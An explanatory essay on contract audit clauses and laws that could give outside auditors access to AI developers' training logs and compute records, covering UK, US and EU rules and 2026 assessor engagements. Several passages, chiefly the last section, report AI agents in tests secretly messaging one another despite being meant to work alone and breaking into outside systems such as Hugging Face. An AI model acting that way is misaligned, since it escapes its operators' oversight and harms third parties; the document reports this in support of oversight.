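# Third-party audit access to AI training logs and compute records

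## How audit clauses in ordinary contracts work

An audit clause is a contract term that lets one party, or someone it appoints, inspect the other party's records, systems or premises. Governments put these clauses in contracts with suppliers, and banks put them in contracts with the firms that run their computers. The clauses exist because one side often pays for or depends on something that only the other side can see, such as the hours worked by a supplier who bills by the hour.

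AI developers are in the same position as the supplier in an ordinary contract. A company that trains a large model has detailed records of what it did and which chips it used, and outsiders mostly have to take its word for what those records contain. A third-party auditor, meaning an organisation independent of the developer that checks the developer's claims or practices using non-public information, would need a legal right to see the records. The audit clause is the obvious template for that right, since lawyers have already argued over nearly every part of it.

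### One clause, taken apart

The Cabinet Office's *Model Services Contract* (2023) is a template for complex, high-risk British government contracts worth more than £20 million, including those for outsourced IT. Its audit terms, set out in the UK government's *Schedule 15 (Financial Reports and Audit Rights)* (2025), give the buyer a right to inspect during the contract and for 18 months after it ends.

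The audit right belongs to the buyer ("the Authority"), which can inspect by itself or through "Audit Agents". These include its own auditors, the National Audit Office, the Treasury and any party the Authority formally appoints for audit work. An outside specialist can therefore carry out the audit but has no right of its own to do so, and the audit stops if the Authority loses interest. The Authority can also audit the supplier's key subcontractors. This matters for AI because when a developer rents its chips, a cloud company holds many of the relevant records.

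The Authority (the buyer) may audit the supplier's compliance with the whole contract, which lists twenty purposes as examples. The UK government's *Model Services Contract Guidance* (2025) says that buyers can audit for any reason. Many of the listed purposes concern money, but at least half do not. The Authority may inspect the supplier's IT environment, review design, development and testing records for the supplier's system, and check that the performance reports it receives match the supplier's internal ones. Auditors examining how a company built an AI model would want to make very similar checks.

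Other contracts define the audit's purpose much more narrowly. The law firm Morgan Lewis advises settling the purpose first because it usually determines how much access the auditor gets, so a fee audit generally covers only whether the fees are correct. One Canadian clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Audit Access Clause in Contracts*, a page of sample clauses from real agreements, lets the owner verify reimbursable costs but excludes any fixed-price portion of the work. That exclusion makes sense if the owner cares only about money, since a party that has agreed to a fixed price has no financial reason to know what the work cost.

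Under the UK schedule, the supplier must provide, on demand, all information within the scope of the audit. It must also give reasonable access to its sites and equipment, including equipment it also uses for other customers, and access to its systems and staff. The supplier must install whatever monitoring tools it needs to measure its performance against the agreed targets. This duty makes the right to inspect more useful because it creates records that the supplier might not otherwise have kept.

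The Authority should try to give 15 working days' notice, though it has no duty to. It may audit the supplier, or any one key subcontractor, no more than twice in a contract year. This cap does not apply when a regulator imposes an audit on the Authority, or when the Authority has reasonable grounds for believing that the supplier has not complied. The exception for suspected non-compliance separates routine audits, which are scheduled and need no suspicion, from for-cause audits, which are extra inspections allowed only after a stated trigger has occurred.

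Confidentiality gets surprisingly little space. The supplier's duty to cooperate is subject to the Authority's general duties of confidence. Inspectors must follow the supplier's security and site procedures, but only those the Authority deems reasonable, and must make reasonable efforts not to disrupt the supplier's work. Some of the clauses that Law Insider reproduces protect the inspected party better. In one managed-services contract, the authority's agents must first sign a confidentiality undertaking in the contractor's favour. In a waste treatment contract, the contractor may withhold documents containing commercially sensitive information unless legislation compels disclosure. The same exemption in an agreement with an AI developer may leave nothing to audit, since the developer could plausibly call almost all of its training records commercially sensitive.

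Under the UK schedule, each side pays its own audit costs, but the supplier reimburses the Authority if the audit reveals a material default. Morgan Lewis notes that in fee audits, the parties often agree instead that costs shift when the audit reveals a fee discrepancy that reaches a threshold of, say, 5 to 10%.

Under the schedule, if the Authority has overpaid, the supplier returns the money with interest and covers the cost of the audit, but the supplier gets nothing extra if the Authority has underpaid. The Authority may also instruct the supplier's internal audit team to do the inspection, and then has unfettered access to the resulting reports and the relevant team members. This is cheaper, but it is a weaker check if the Authority suspects the supplier of lying.

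### Why the right outlives the contract, and for how long

Breaches surface late. Under the UK schedule, the supplier has six months after the contract ends to deliver its final reconciliation report, so an audit right that ended with the contract would expire before the last figures arrived. Extending the right for eighteen months after the contract ends leaves a year to check them, which is probably a good part of why that period was chosen.

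The supplier also loses its commercial reasons to cooperate when the contract ends. While the contract runs, the buyer can deduct an overpayment from the next bill, and the supplier wants to win the renewal. In its guidance on handing a service over to a new supplier, the UK government warns buyers that the cooperation they get will probably depend on why the contract ended. Buyers most want to inspect suppliers they dismissed for poor performance, but those suppliers are the least inclined to help. Without a written audit right that continues after the contract ends, the buyer can only ask for cooperation or sue.

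The survival period is the time after a contract ends during which the right to inspect continues. The retention period is the time for which a party must keep records, whether or not anyone may inspect them. Drafters often set the two separately, which can produce odd results. The UK schedule has a general survival period of 18 months, but the supplier must keep its "open book" data, the detailed breakdown of costs and profit behind its charges, and give access to it for seven years. It must also provide a staff member to explain the figures, but only for 18 months. After that, the Authority can still read the data, but nobody has to explain it. This is tolerable for a company's accounts, but it might not be for a training log full of internal abbreviations.

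Fee audits have the shortest survival periods, which Morgan Lewis puts at up to one year after termination. That suits their narrow scope, since the invoices are all in and a competent accountant can check them in one cycle.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the rulebook for US federal purchasing. Its audit clause for negotiated contracts, *52.215-2 Audit and Records-Negotiation* (2020), requires the contractor to make its records available until three years after final payment. Other parts of the FAR can shorten that period for particular records, and statutes or other clauses can lengthen it. Because the three years start at final payment, a contractor cannot use them up while the parties are still settling the bill.

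The retention period is longer in two cases. If the government terminates the contract wholly or in part, records of the terminated work must stay available until three years after any final termination settlement. Records relating to an appeal, a lawsuit or a claim must stay available until its final resolution. This second extension helps only if the dispute starts before the records are gone. It works much like a preservation hold, a duty to stop deleting specified records while a question or dispute about them is open.

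The same clause lets the Comptroller General, who heads the congressional audit office, examine directly pertinent records and interview current employees, but it does not require the contractor to create or keep any record that it doesn't already maintain in the ordinary course of business or under a provision of law. This limit would matter a great deal for AI, because a developer bound by similar wording could keep sparse logs without breaching the clause.

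The text of FAR 52.215-2 codified as of 13 March 2026 still has the three-year period, but the regulation around it is changing. Under the DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026), defence contracting officers have since 16 March used a revised version of Part 15, which prescribes this clause, in place of the codified one. According to Mondaq's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking To Implement FAR Overhaul*, virtually all federal agencies have adopted similar interim rewrites, and the council in charge is considering renumbering every clause. The National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026) describes the permanent changes to Part 15 and its associated clauses that the council proposed on 18 September. Anyone borrowing from 52.215-2 should therefore copy its wording into the new contract rather than rely on the clause number.

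Some access periods are longer still, and they start at different points. The Canadian clause with the fixed-price exclusion gives access for four years after the work. A rule reprinted by FindLaw for certain subcontracts under Medicare, the US health programme for older people, gives access for four years after the services are delivered. Law Insider's *Common use of RECORDS, AUDIT ACCESS AND OPEN BOOK DATA Clause* includes a sample that requires a supplier to keep accounts for seven years after the contract and open them to auditors. Contracts Finder's *Schedule 15 Audit Access*, from a public contract, provides access until the latest of several dates, including seven years after the term ends, the close of all pending disputes, and the date when the authority's own policies no longer require the records. The authority may amend those policies, so it can in effect extend the period by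 itself.

Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, has the longest fixed period here. States pay managed care organisations to run much of it, and those organisations hire subcontractors. A federal rule, reprinted by FindLaw, requires every such subcontract to give government auditors a right of inspection for ten years from the end of the contract period or from the completion of any audit, whichever is later. Public money passes through several organisations before it pays for a patient's care, and problems at the subcontractor level can presumably take years to reach anyone who would act on them.

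### What suspicion unlocks

Most of these clauses treat a suspected breach differently from a routine check. They vary widely in how they define a suspected breach and in what the auditing party gains when that definition is met.

| Contract | Trigger | What it unlocks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK model contract, frequency | Reasonable grounds for believing the supplier has not complied | More than two audits a year | UK government |
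| UK model contract, secrecy | Actual or suspected fraud, impropriety or accounting mistakes, or an actual or threatened security breach | The buyer need not tell the supplier what it is investigating | UK government |
| Managed-services contract, clause 32 | An investigation into suspected fraud, other impropriety or default | Immediate access to records, sites and staff, during the contract or at any time afterwards | Law Insider |
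| Medicaid subcontracts | A state or federal agency determines that there is a reasonable possibility of fraud or similar risk | Audit "at any time" | FindLaw |
| Medicare health plans | The federal agency in charge determines that there is a reasonable possibility of fraud | The agency may reopen a final settlement | FindLaw |

Clause 32 and the UK model contract have the same basic survival period of 18 months, but they differ when a buyer finds evidence of fraud later, say two years after the contract ended. Under clause 32, the buyer can still audit immediately. Under the model contract, the general audit right has expired, because reasonable grounds for suspicion lift the cap on the number of audits but don't extend the 18 months. The buyer still has the open-book data, and the National Audit Office keeps any powers that legislation gives it, but the buyer no longer has access to the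 systems and staff. Copying the model contract's suspicion exception therefore doesn't solve the problem of late discovery.

Clause 32 has the opposite fault. Its trigger includes suspected "default", which read literally covers any breach, and the clause does not say that the suspicion must be reasonable. In theory, a late report could give the buyer access to the contractor's premises indefinitely. However, if the investigation finds nothing wrong, the contractor recovers its reasonable expenses for helping, which discourages groundless investigations without making the buyer prove anything in advance.

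"At any time" in the Medicaid rule could mean without notice, after the ten years have run out, or both. The rule is clearer than the UK wording about who decides, since it names the agencies whose determination counts. None of these texts describes a neutral person who rules on the suspicion before the inspectors arrive. Reasonable suspicion is roughly a belief in a possible breach that rests on specific facts but falls short of proof. In practice, the inspecting party first decides for itself whether it has reasonable suspicion, and any dispute about that decision comes later.

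Under the Medicare rule for health plans, the ordinary audit right lasts three years from the final settlement for a contract period, and a termination, dispute or fraud can restart those three years from any resulting settlement. The agency can also require a plan to keep a particular group of records longer if it sees a special need and tells the plan at least 30 days before the normal disposal date. This is useful because the agency doesn't have to allege anything and the plan only has to provide some extra storage.

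### Access to systems as well as papers

The basic audit clause covers books and records. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes that an auditor may also need access to facilities, systems, software, staff and subcontractors, which the drafter has to add explicitly. Older clauses have expanded to cover some of these. In the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) clause, "records" includes computer data, and where the price depends on the contractor's costs, the government can inspect the plants where the work is done. A one-sentence US Labor Department clause, *2952.242-70 Access to Contractor Business Systems* (2019), requires the contractor to provide access, on request, to the systems associated with performing the work.

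A printout from a company's database shows only the results of the query the company chose. An inspector with access to the database can run other queries and see what the printout left out.

European financial law goes furthest in requiring audit rights. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs how banks, insurers and other financial firms manage their dependence on technology. Article 30 lists terms that must appear in their contracts with technology providers. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the financial firm, a third party it appoints, and the firm's regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". They may copy relevant documents on site if the documents are critical to the provider's operations. Other contracts and internal policies must not limit these rights, so a provider can't refuse access by citing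 a confidentiality agreement with someone else.

"Unrestricted" access is difficult in practice because a cloud provider's machines hold many customers' data, and one bank's inspector should not see another bank's files. Article 30 therefore lets the parties agree on alternative levels of assurance where other clients' rights are affected. The provider must also give details of the scope, procedure and frequency of inspections. The smallest financial firms may agree to delegate their audit rights to an independent third party appointed by the provider. This is better than having no auditor, but it weakens the audit right because a company that chooses its own auditor has a conflict of interest.

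The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) specifies the audit methods. A financial firm can use its own auditors or appoint outside ones, and several customers of one provider can pool their audits. It can also use certificates and audit reports that the provider supplies, which are much cheaper for everyone, but over time it must not rely on those alone. It has to check that they cover the systems it cares about, that they are not obsolete, and that the auditors tested whether the key controls work. It must also keep a contractual right to audit at its own discretion. This is a good model for any industry where the inspected party would rather supply certificates than give auditors direct access to its systems.

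DORA also gives regulators direct powers over technology providers they have designated as critical. Officials may enter premises, seal records and inspect any relevant systems, networks, devices and data. They normally give reasonable notice, but can skip it in an emergency or where a warning would make the inspection ineffective. If a provider resists, regulators can require its financial customers to end their contracts with it, a threat that depends on those contracts still being in force. Article 30 provides the deepest access of the clauses described here, but it sets no survival period, so any audit rights after termination depend on what the parties negotiate.

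### What changes when the records belong to an AI developer

A training run is one continuous or resumed process of using data to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The training log records the run's settings, loss curves (which track the model's error during training), data order, restarts, and any interventions by staff. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one point in training, often with the state needed to resume from there. A rollout is the recorded sequence of a model's outputs and actions on one task during training or testing.

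A compute record shows which chips ran which jobs and for how long. It may consist of logs from the scheduling software, readings from the chips, cloud bills or data on electricity use. The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. A large training run involves so many FLOPs that people write the total as a power of ten.

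The clauses above already deal with the kinds of things these definitions describe. A training log is a record in the form of computer data, a cloud company is a subcontractor, and the UK government already claims the right to see how a supplier designed and tested its system. The difficulty is that an ordinary audit clause protects a paying counterparty, while an audit of an AI developer would mostly protect outsiders whom the model might harm and who have not bought anything from the developer or signed a contract with it.

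Many terms of an ordinary audit clause depend on the buyer paying the supplier. The cost of the audit shifts to the supplier when the fees are wrong by some percentage, but an outsider has paid no fees. The remedy for overcharging is a refund, which doesn't help someone worried about a dangerous model. The audit right survives for a period counted from the final payment or the end of the term, and the relationship between a developer and the public has neither. An outsider would also find it harder to establish reasonable grounds for suspicion. A buyer can draw them from invoices and late deliveries, while an outsider may see only a finished product and a press release. Even the developer's paying customers are doubtful stand-ins for the public, since they want a model that works and is cheap, and might prefer not to know how it was made.

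The Medicaid and DORA clauses come closest to a solution. Both give someone outside the contract a right to inspect, because the law requires the parties to include it. But Medicaid auditors are following public money through a chain of contracts, and a bank's regulator already has authority over the bank. An auditor who wants a developer's training logs on behalf of the general public starts with neither of these grounds for access.

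## Who could hold a right to inspect an AI developer's records

Under the rule of privity, a contract normally creates rights and duties only for the people who made it. If a developer promises a customer that it will keep complete training logs and then deletes them, the customer can sue for breach of contract, but a research institute that read about the promise cannot, nor can someone whom the model later harms. Courts have traditionally reasoned that outsiders gave nothing in return for the promise, and that the parties should be free to change their agreement without consulting them.

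Under privity, two parties also cannot impose contractual duties on a third. If an auditor and a developer agree that the auditor may read the job records of the cloud company that supplied the chips, the cloud company has no duty to the auditor under that contract unless it also signs. An auditor who wants compute records may therefore need two contracts, one with the developer and one with the cloud company.

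### The routes around privity

An auditor can get the right to inspect a developer's records from its own contract with the developer, someone else's contract that names the auditor, a condition that a powerful business partner imposes on the developer, or a statute. These sources differ in who can enforce the right, who can give it up, and how much of it remains after a dispute between the parties.

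| Route | Who can enforce access | Who can waive it | When the relationship ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract between auditor and developer | The auditor | The auditor | Access stops unless a survival clause extends it |
| Term in another contract that benefits the auditor | The auditor, and usually the party that obtained the promise | The contracting parties, until the auditor accepts the term or relies on it | Access stops unless the term outlasts the contract |
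| Condition set by a government buyer, insurer, investor or cloud provider | Whoever set the condition | Whoever set the condition | The leverage goes, and only written survival terms remain |
| Statute | The authority that the statute names | Nobody by private agreement, though the authority may choose not to act | The duty continues for as long as the law covers the developer |

Developers today typically share non-public information under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a private audit industry. The paper adds that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

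An auditor with such a contract can sue if the developer denies it access to a training log, but courts usually award only money for the loss, which may be just part of the auditor's fee. To get access, the auditor would need an order compelling the developer to open the log, which English and American judges grant at their discretion. It would also be suing a client that it probably hopes will hire it again.

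English law relaxed privity in the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999. An outsider can now enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term purports to benefit the outsider and nothing in the contract shows that the parties intended otherwise. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description. A clause could therefore benefit every auditor on an official register, including auditors that don't exist yet. Once an auditor has told the developer that it accepts the term, the parties generally can't cancel or change it without the auditor's consent. But the contract can reserve their power to do so, and a careful lawyer for the developer will probably ask for that.

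When an outsider sues to enforce a contract, American courts ask whether the parties intended to benefit the outsider or the outsider merely happens to gain. This test can be hard to meet under a government contract. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let a county that ran public health facilities sue drugmakers for charging those facilities more than the price caps in the drugmakers' agreements with the federal government. The Court reasoned that Congress had left enforcement to the government. An auditor who hopes to use a developer's government contract should therefore insist on an express right to enforce the access term.

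Business partners have more leverage than auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with particularly strong ones for health and defence. They also recommend that governments require the developers they buy from to carry explicit insurance for AI risks, which would give insurers a reason to inspect the developers' records. If a developer refuses access, a government buyer can cancel the contract and an insurer can decline to renew the policy, without having to prove to a judge how much money access to a log is worth.

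Each business partner wants the records for its own purposes. An insurer cares about the losses it would have to pay for, which may exclude the largest ones. An investor can demand information before putting money in, and Mondaq advises investors to ask whether a company has commissioned an AI audit, what it found and how the company fixed the problems. But an investor who learns something alarming after investing would share any loss and may prefer to keep quiet. A cloud provider could cut off a developer's access to chips, but it would lose one of its largest customers, and some providers own shares in developers or train competing models. Each of these partners can drop the audit condition in exchange for a better price.

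When a statute requires a developer to open its records to inspection, the duty doesn't depend on anyone's agreement. The developer can't negotiate it away, and it doesn't lapse if the developer and an auditor stop speaking. But enforcement falls to whichever office the legislature chose, and that office may have other priorities.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union already has such a statute in force. *Article 91* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, lets the Commission request the compliance documents that a provider of a general-purpose model has drawn up, or any additional information necessary to assess the provider's compliance. This power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's page on the article. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes it as the foundation of enforcement.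 The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can't judge compliance without reliable information about how developers trained them.

The compliance documents must describe the training process and state the computing resources used, which gives the Commission a compute total but not the records behind it. Article 91 does not mention training logs or compute records, but its "additional information" wording is broad enough to cover them if the Commission can explain why it needs them to assess compliance. The request must also specify what information the Commission wants, and an outside office may not know which records a developer keeps. The AI Office could ask the provider about this in the "structured dialogue" it may hold before the request.

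*Article 92*, in the same European Commission text, lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across the Union. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this, and may request access to the model through APIs, the interfaces that let other software query it, or through other technical means, including source code.

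An expert could therefore examine a model even if its developer would never have hired them. But the expert acts on the Commission's behalf and has no right of their own, much like the Audit Agents in the UK government's model contract. Article 92 also concerns access to "the general-purpose AI model", so an expert who wants last year's scheduler logs will probably have to persuade the Commission to request them under Article 91. Neither article lets officials enter premises or seal records, although EU financial law allows both for critical technology providers. The Act caps the fine for refusing at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

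The AI Act's coverage of unreleased models is disputed. The Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a provider puts a model on the market or into service. In October 2026 The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after AI agents from both companies broke into outsiders' systems during tests. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such tests. This matters because developers often run their newest models internally first. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the July breach at Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, began in an internal OpenAI test of an unreleased model.

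There are at least two replies to those lawyers. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test that reaches another company's live systems, even unintentionally, looks a lot like that. Also, once a developer releases a model, its compliance documents have to cover how it trained and tested that model, so the exemption doesn't exclude the earlier work from those documents. The Commission's claim to training records is therefore fairly strong for a model on sale, and uncertain for one that only the developer has used.

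### California approves auditors but requires no audits

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules, the Act mainly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It gives no outside auditor a right to see training records.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September. As Mondaq explains, AB 1405 will require anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California to register with a state agency from 2029. Registered auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign to an audit anyone who had material responsibility for its subject at the developer within the previous 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of independent verification organisations (IVOs), which must demonstrate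 expertise in assessing AI risks.

Neither law obliges a developer to obtain an audit, so even a state-approved auditor will see only what the developer agrees to show it. SB 813 gives the developer a modest incentive to agree, because an audit "is relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from its model. AB 1405 also requires each audit report to describe the audit's limitations, so the report should mention any refusal to open the training logs.

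Executive Order N-9-26, which Newsom signed on 18 September, brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year. It also convened experts to consider placing IVOs on site at frontier companies. The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would have the state require independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A verifier who works during training would presumably need the logs as the run produces them, but the summary of the recommendations includes no express right to records. The recommendations are also not binding. Illinois's enacted law goes further, with annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam.

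### The bills in Congress

Three federal bills would create audit or evaluation duties for frontier developers, but none of them is law. Of these, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, has the most detailed published access terms. Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July. It has two levels of outside review, depending on the developer's size over the previous three years.

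A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would have to hire a third-party auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to retain a federally licensed IVO. The IVO would continuously assess whether the framework and safeguards were adequate, including for models the developer uses only internally.

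The annual auditor would get timely access to "all materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer could require the auditor to read it all on site and could restrict note-taking and copying. IVOs would get somewhat better terms: they could request unredacted records, the developer's security rules would have to be narrowly tailored, and the IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on its access. A July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes this as access "at any time", which is broader than the timely access upon request that the bill provides.

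These provisions don't name training logs, checkpoints or compute records, but "records" and "systems" cover all three in ordinary English, so any dispute would be over what is reasonably necessary. A developer might argue that nobody needs to know the order of the training data in a two-year-old run to check compliance with a published framework. The case for access to compute records is stronger than for most other records, because the bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An outsider can hardly check whether a model exceeds that threshold without seeing what ran on the chips.

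If a developer refused an IVO access, the IVO could not sue under the bill's enforcement terms, but it could refer the violation to the US Attorney General and to any state attorneys general who had opted in. Those officials could seek an injunction and a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The developer and the IVO could not agree to waive the duty to give access, although the IVO could achieve much the same result by never asking for the logs. If the developer replaced its IVO, the new IVO would have a reason for access and the old one no longer would.

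Broadband Breakfast reports that the revised bill, according to Trahan's section-by-section summary of 19 November, would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. The July version would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on audits. The revised text had not appeared as of 26 November, so the July wording is still the best guide to what an auditor could see. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill, has not formally signed on to the new one.

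Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on IVOs to do the checking. Refusing to show records could therefore make a developer miss its release date, which would probably deter refusals better than a fine. It would not help an auditor who wants the logs of a model already on sale.

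The SAFE AI Act would instead embed government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. This would avoid the problem of auditors depending on their clients. As Hashim and colleagues point out, most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. In their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise civil penalties and an outside check on companies' work but do not mention access to records. Evaluators who test a finished model may never need its training logs, so embedding them in companies doesn't establish whether they could inspect those logs.

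### The White House accord

While these bills are pending, the main federal commitment is a one-page pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. According to the National Law Review, under the accord each company should have internal controls that cover training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results.

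The accord is not legally binding and has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no qualifications or independence standards for the auditor and doesn't require anyone to publish the findings. It also doesn't specify which records the auditor may see or how long access lasts. A company could hire an auditor for two weeks, show it a slide presentation about its controls, and plausibly claim to have kept the pledge. One sentence near the end says it may make sense over time to turn these steps into law.

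Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has since set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. No federal audit law is in force, so these auditors will depend on direct contracts with the developers and will probably get only the access to logs and compute records that those contracts provide. The auditors have been negotiating under the deadline, which gives developers a reason to sign short contracts.

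### Should access depend on the developer's consent?

Hardly anyone in this debate still objects to outside audits as such. Rep. Sam Liccardo named third-party auditing as a measure that both large developers and safety advocates support (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). OpenAI backs the audit mandate in the FRONTIER Act without endorsing the whole bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which would have evaluators registered with the Commerce Department regularly review developers (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed embedding evaluators with "employee-like access" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). The remaining disputes are over who appoints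 the auditors, what they can see and who can make a developer comply.

The argument for a statute starts from the developer's power over an auditor it hires. The developer chooses the auditor, pays it and can drop it. An auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason not to press for a log the developer would rather withhold. If it does press, the developer can replace it with an auditor that may never learn of the request. Brundage and colleagues worry about companies shopping for favourable auditors. They propose standard terms of engagement, cooling-off periods for staff who move between developers and auditors, and ways to pay auditors other than through the audited company. Developers could adopt all of these measures voluntarily, but those with something to hide are the least likely to do so.

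Supporters of mandatory audits also point to the stakes. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, argues that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* accepts voluntary checks for everyday risks but considers catastrophic risks too serious for checks to be optional. This distinction seems right to me because buyers of ordinary software can switch suppliers after a bad experience, whereas the victims of a catastrophe may never have been customers.

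A mandate alone doesn't make auditors independent, however. Under the July FRONTIER Act text, the developer chooses its IVO, and the section on IVOs has no rule against replacing one for being too thorough. The bill relies on licensing to limit the damage. IVOs must show that they are independent of the industry, and the government must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified prove inadequately protected, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer ignored it. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO model and campaigns for it, expects licensed verifiers to compete by improving their methods, but they might also compete by being lenient, at least until something goes wrong.

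Opponents of compulsory access object to its cost, the shortage of auditors and the risk of exposing secrets. Cost is the weakest objection for the largest developers. If a year of IVO work cost $10 million, to take an illustrative figure, that would be a thousandth of the $10 billion in spending that brings a developer under the requirement. Cost could matter more for a company just over the $1 billion threshold, but that company would need only the annual compliance audit.

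The shortage of qualified auditors is more serious. Brundage and colleagues consider increasing the supply of auditors without lowering quality one of the field's most urgent problems, and they warn that auditing could become a checkbox exercise. They also judge that the deepest levels of assurance, at which an auditor could rule out material deception by the developer, are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. If a law requires thousands of hours of expert work and there aren't enough experts to do it, unqualified people will sign off on the audits.

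The FRONTIER Act would partly address the shortage. Its IVO requirement would begin no sooner than a year after the government first licenses an IVO with capacity to take on the work, and IVOs could subcontract specialised parts. The Act would also shield IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they assessed, which should attract entrants but would remove one reason to be careful. The shortage is a poor reason to prefer voluntary audits to compulsory ones, since both need the same people and frontier developers are already hiring at the same time to meet the White House deadline.

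The objection about secrets is strongest when the government can read the records. NetChoice, a technology industry group, warned that the audit and data-sharing rules in the bill's June draft could put trade secrets and private records at risk, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July text would let the Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security and the Attorney General obtain an IVO's unredacted report and supporting materials on request. If the IVO copies training logs into its files, officials could get those too. A leak could give years of research to a competitor or a foreign government, and the government might use the records for other purposes if it were already in dispute with the developer.

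On-site reading reduces this risk, because an auditor who takes away only conclusions has much less to pass on. The bill also exempts materials sent to the government from freedom-of-information requests. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms. These protections don't shield a developer from officials who are entitled to ask for information, so the objection still applies to the SAFE AI Act's embedded government evaluators and, to a lesser degree, to the Commission's powers in Europe. It is much weaker against a law under which a developer must open its logs to a private auditor and the state learns only whether the auditor was satisfied.

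The one advantage contracts still have over all of these laws is that they can be specific. The phrase "records reasonably necessary" leaves room for dispute over which records it covers. A contract could avoid that dispute by naming scheduler logs, checkpoints and restart histories, and the parties can update the list faster than a legislature can. An AI law modelled on the EU financial and Medicaid rules could set the minimum access, bar the developer from cancelling it, and leave the list of records to the contract.

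## What outside assessors have been allowed to see

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let outsiders read some of their internal records on terms that are at least partly public. METR, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI models, took part in all three of the main engagements. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes its inquiry into the July attack on Hugging Face. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic opened its internal systems to six METR staff in October. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the blog thezvi quote much of what the parties announced.

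| | OpenAI, July to August | Anthropic, from October | OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Two METR staff, one from Redwood Research | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, Goodfire |
| Records open to them | About 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see | Checkpoints, rollouts, and monitoring and intervention records, depending on the assessor |
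| Closed to them | The main model; direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, though accounts differ | Internal chat on Slack; material outside each agreed scope |
| Duration | Six days over three visits | No end date reported | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Control over publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may contest publicly | For Apollo, confidentiality redactions and a rule on what employees say |
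| Return afterwards | At OpenAI's invitation | No right reported | No right reported |
| Source | METR | Reuters | thezvi, ITPro |

### Six days at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test. The company meant each agent to work alone, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

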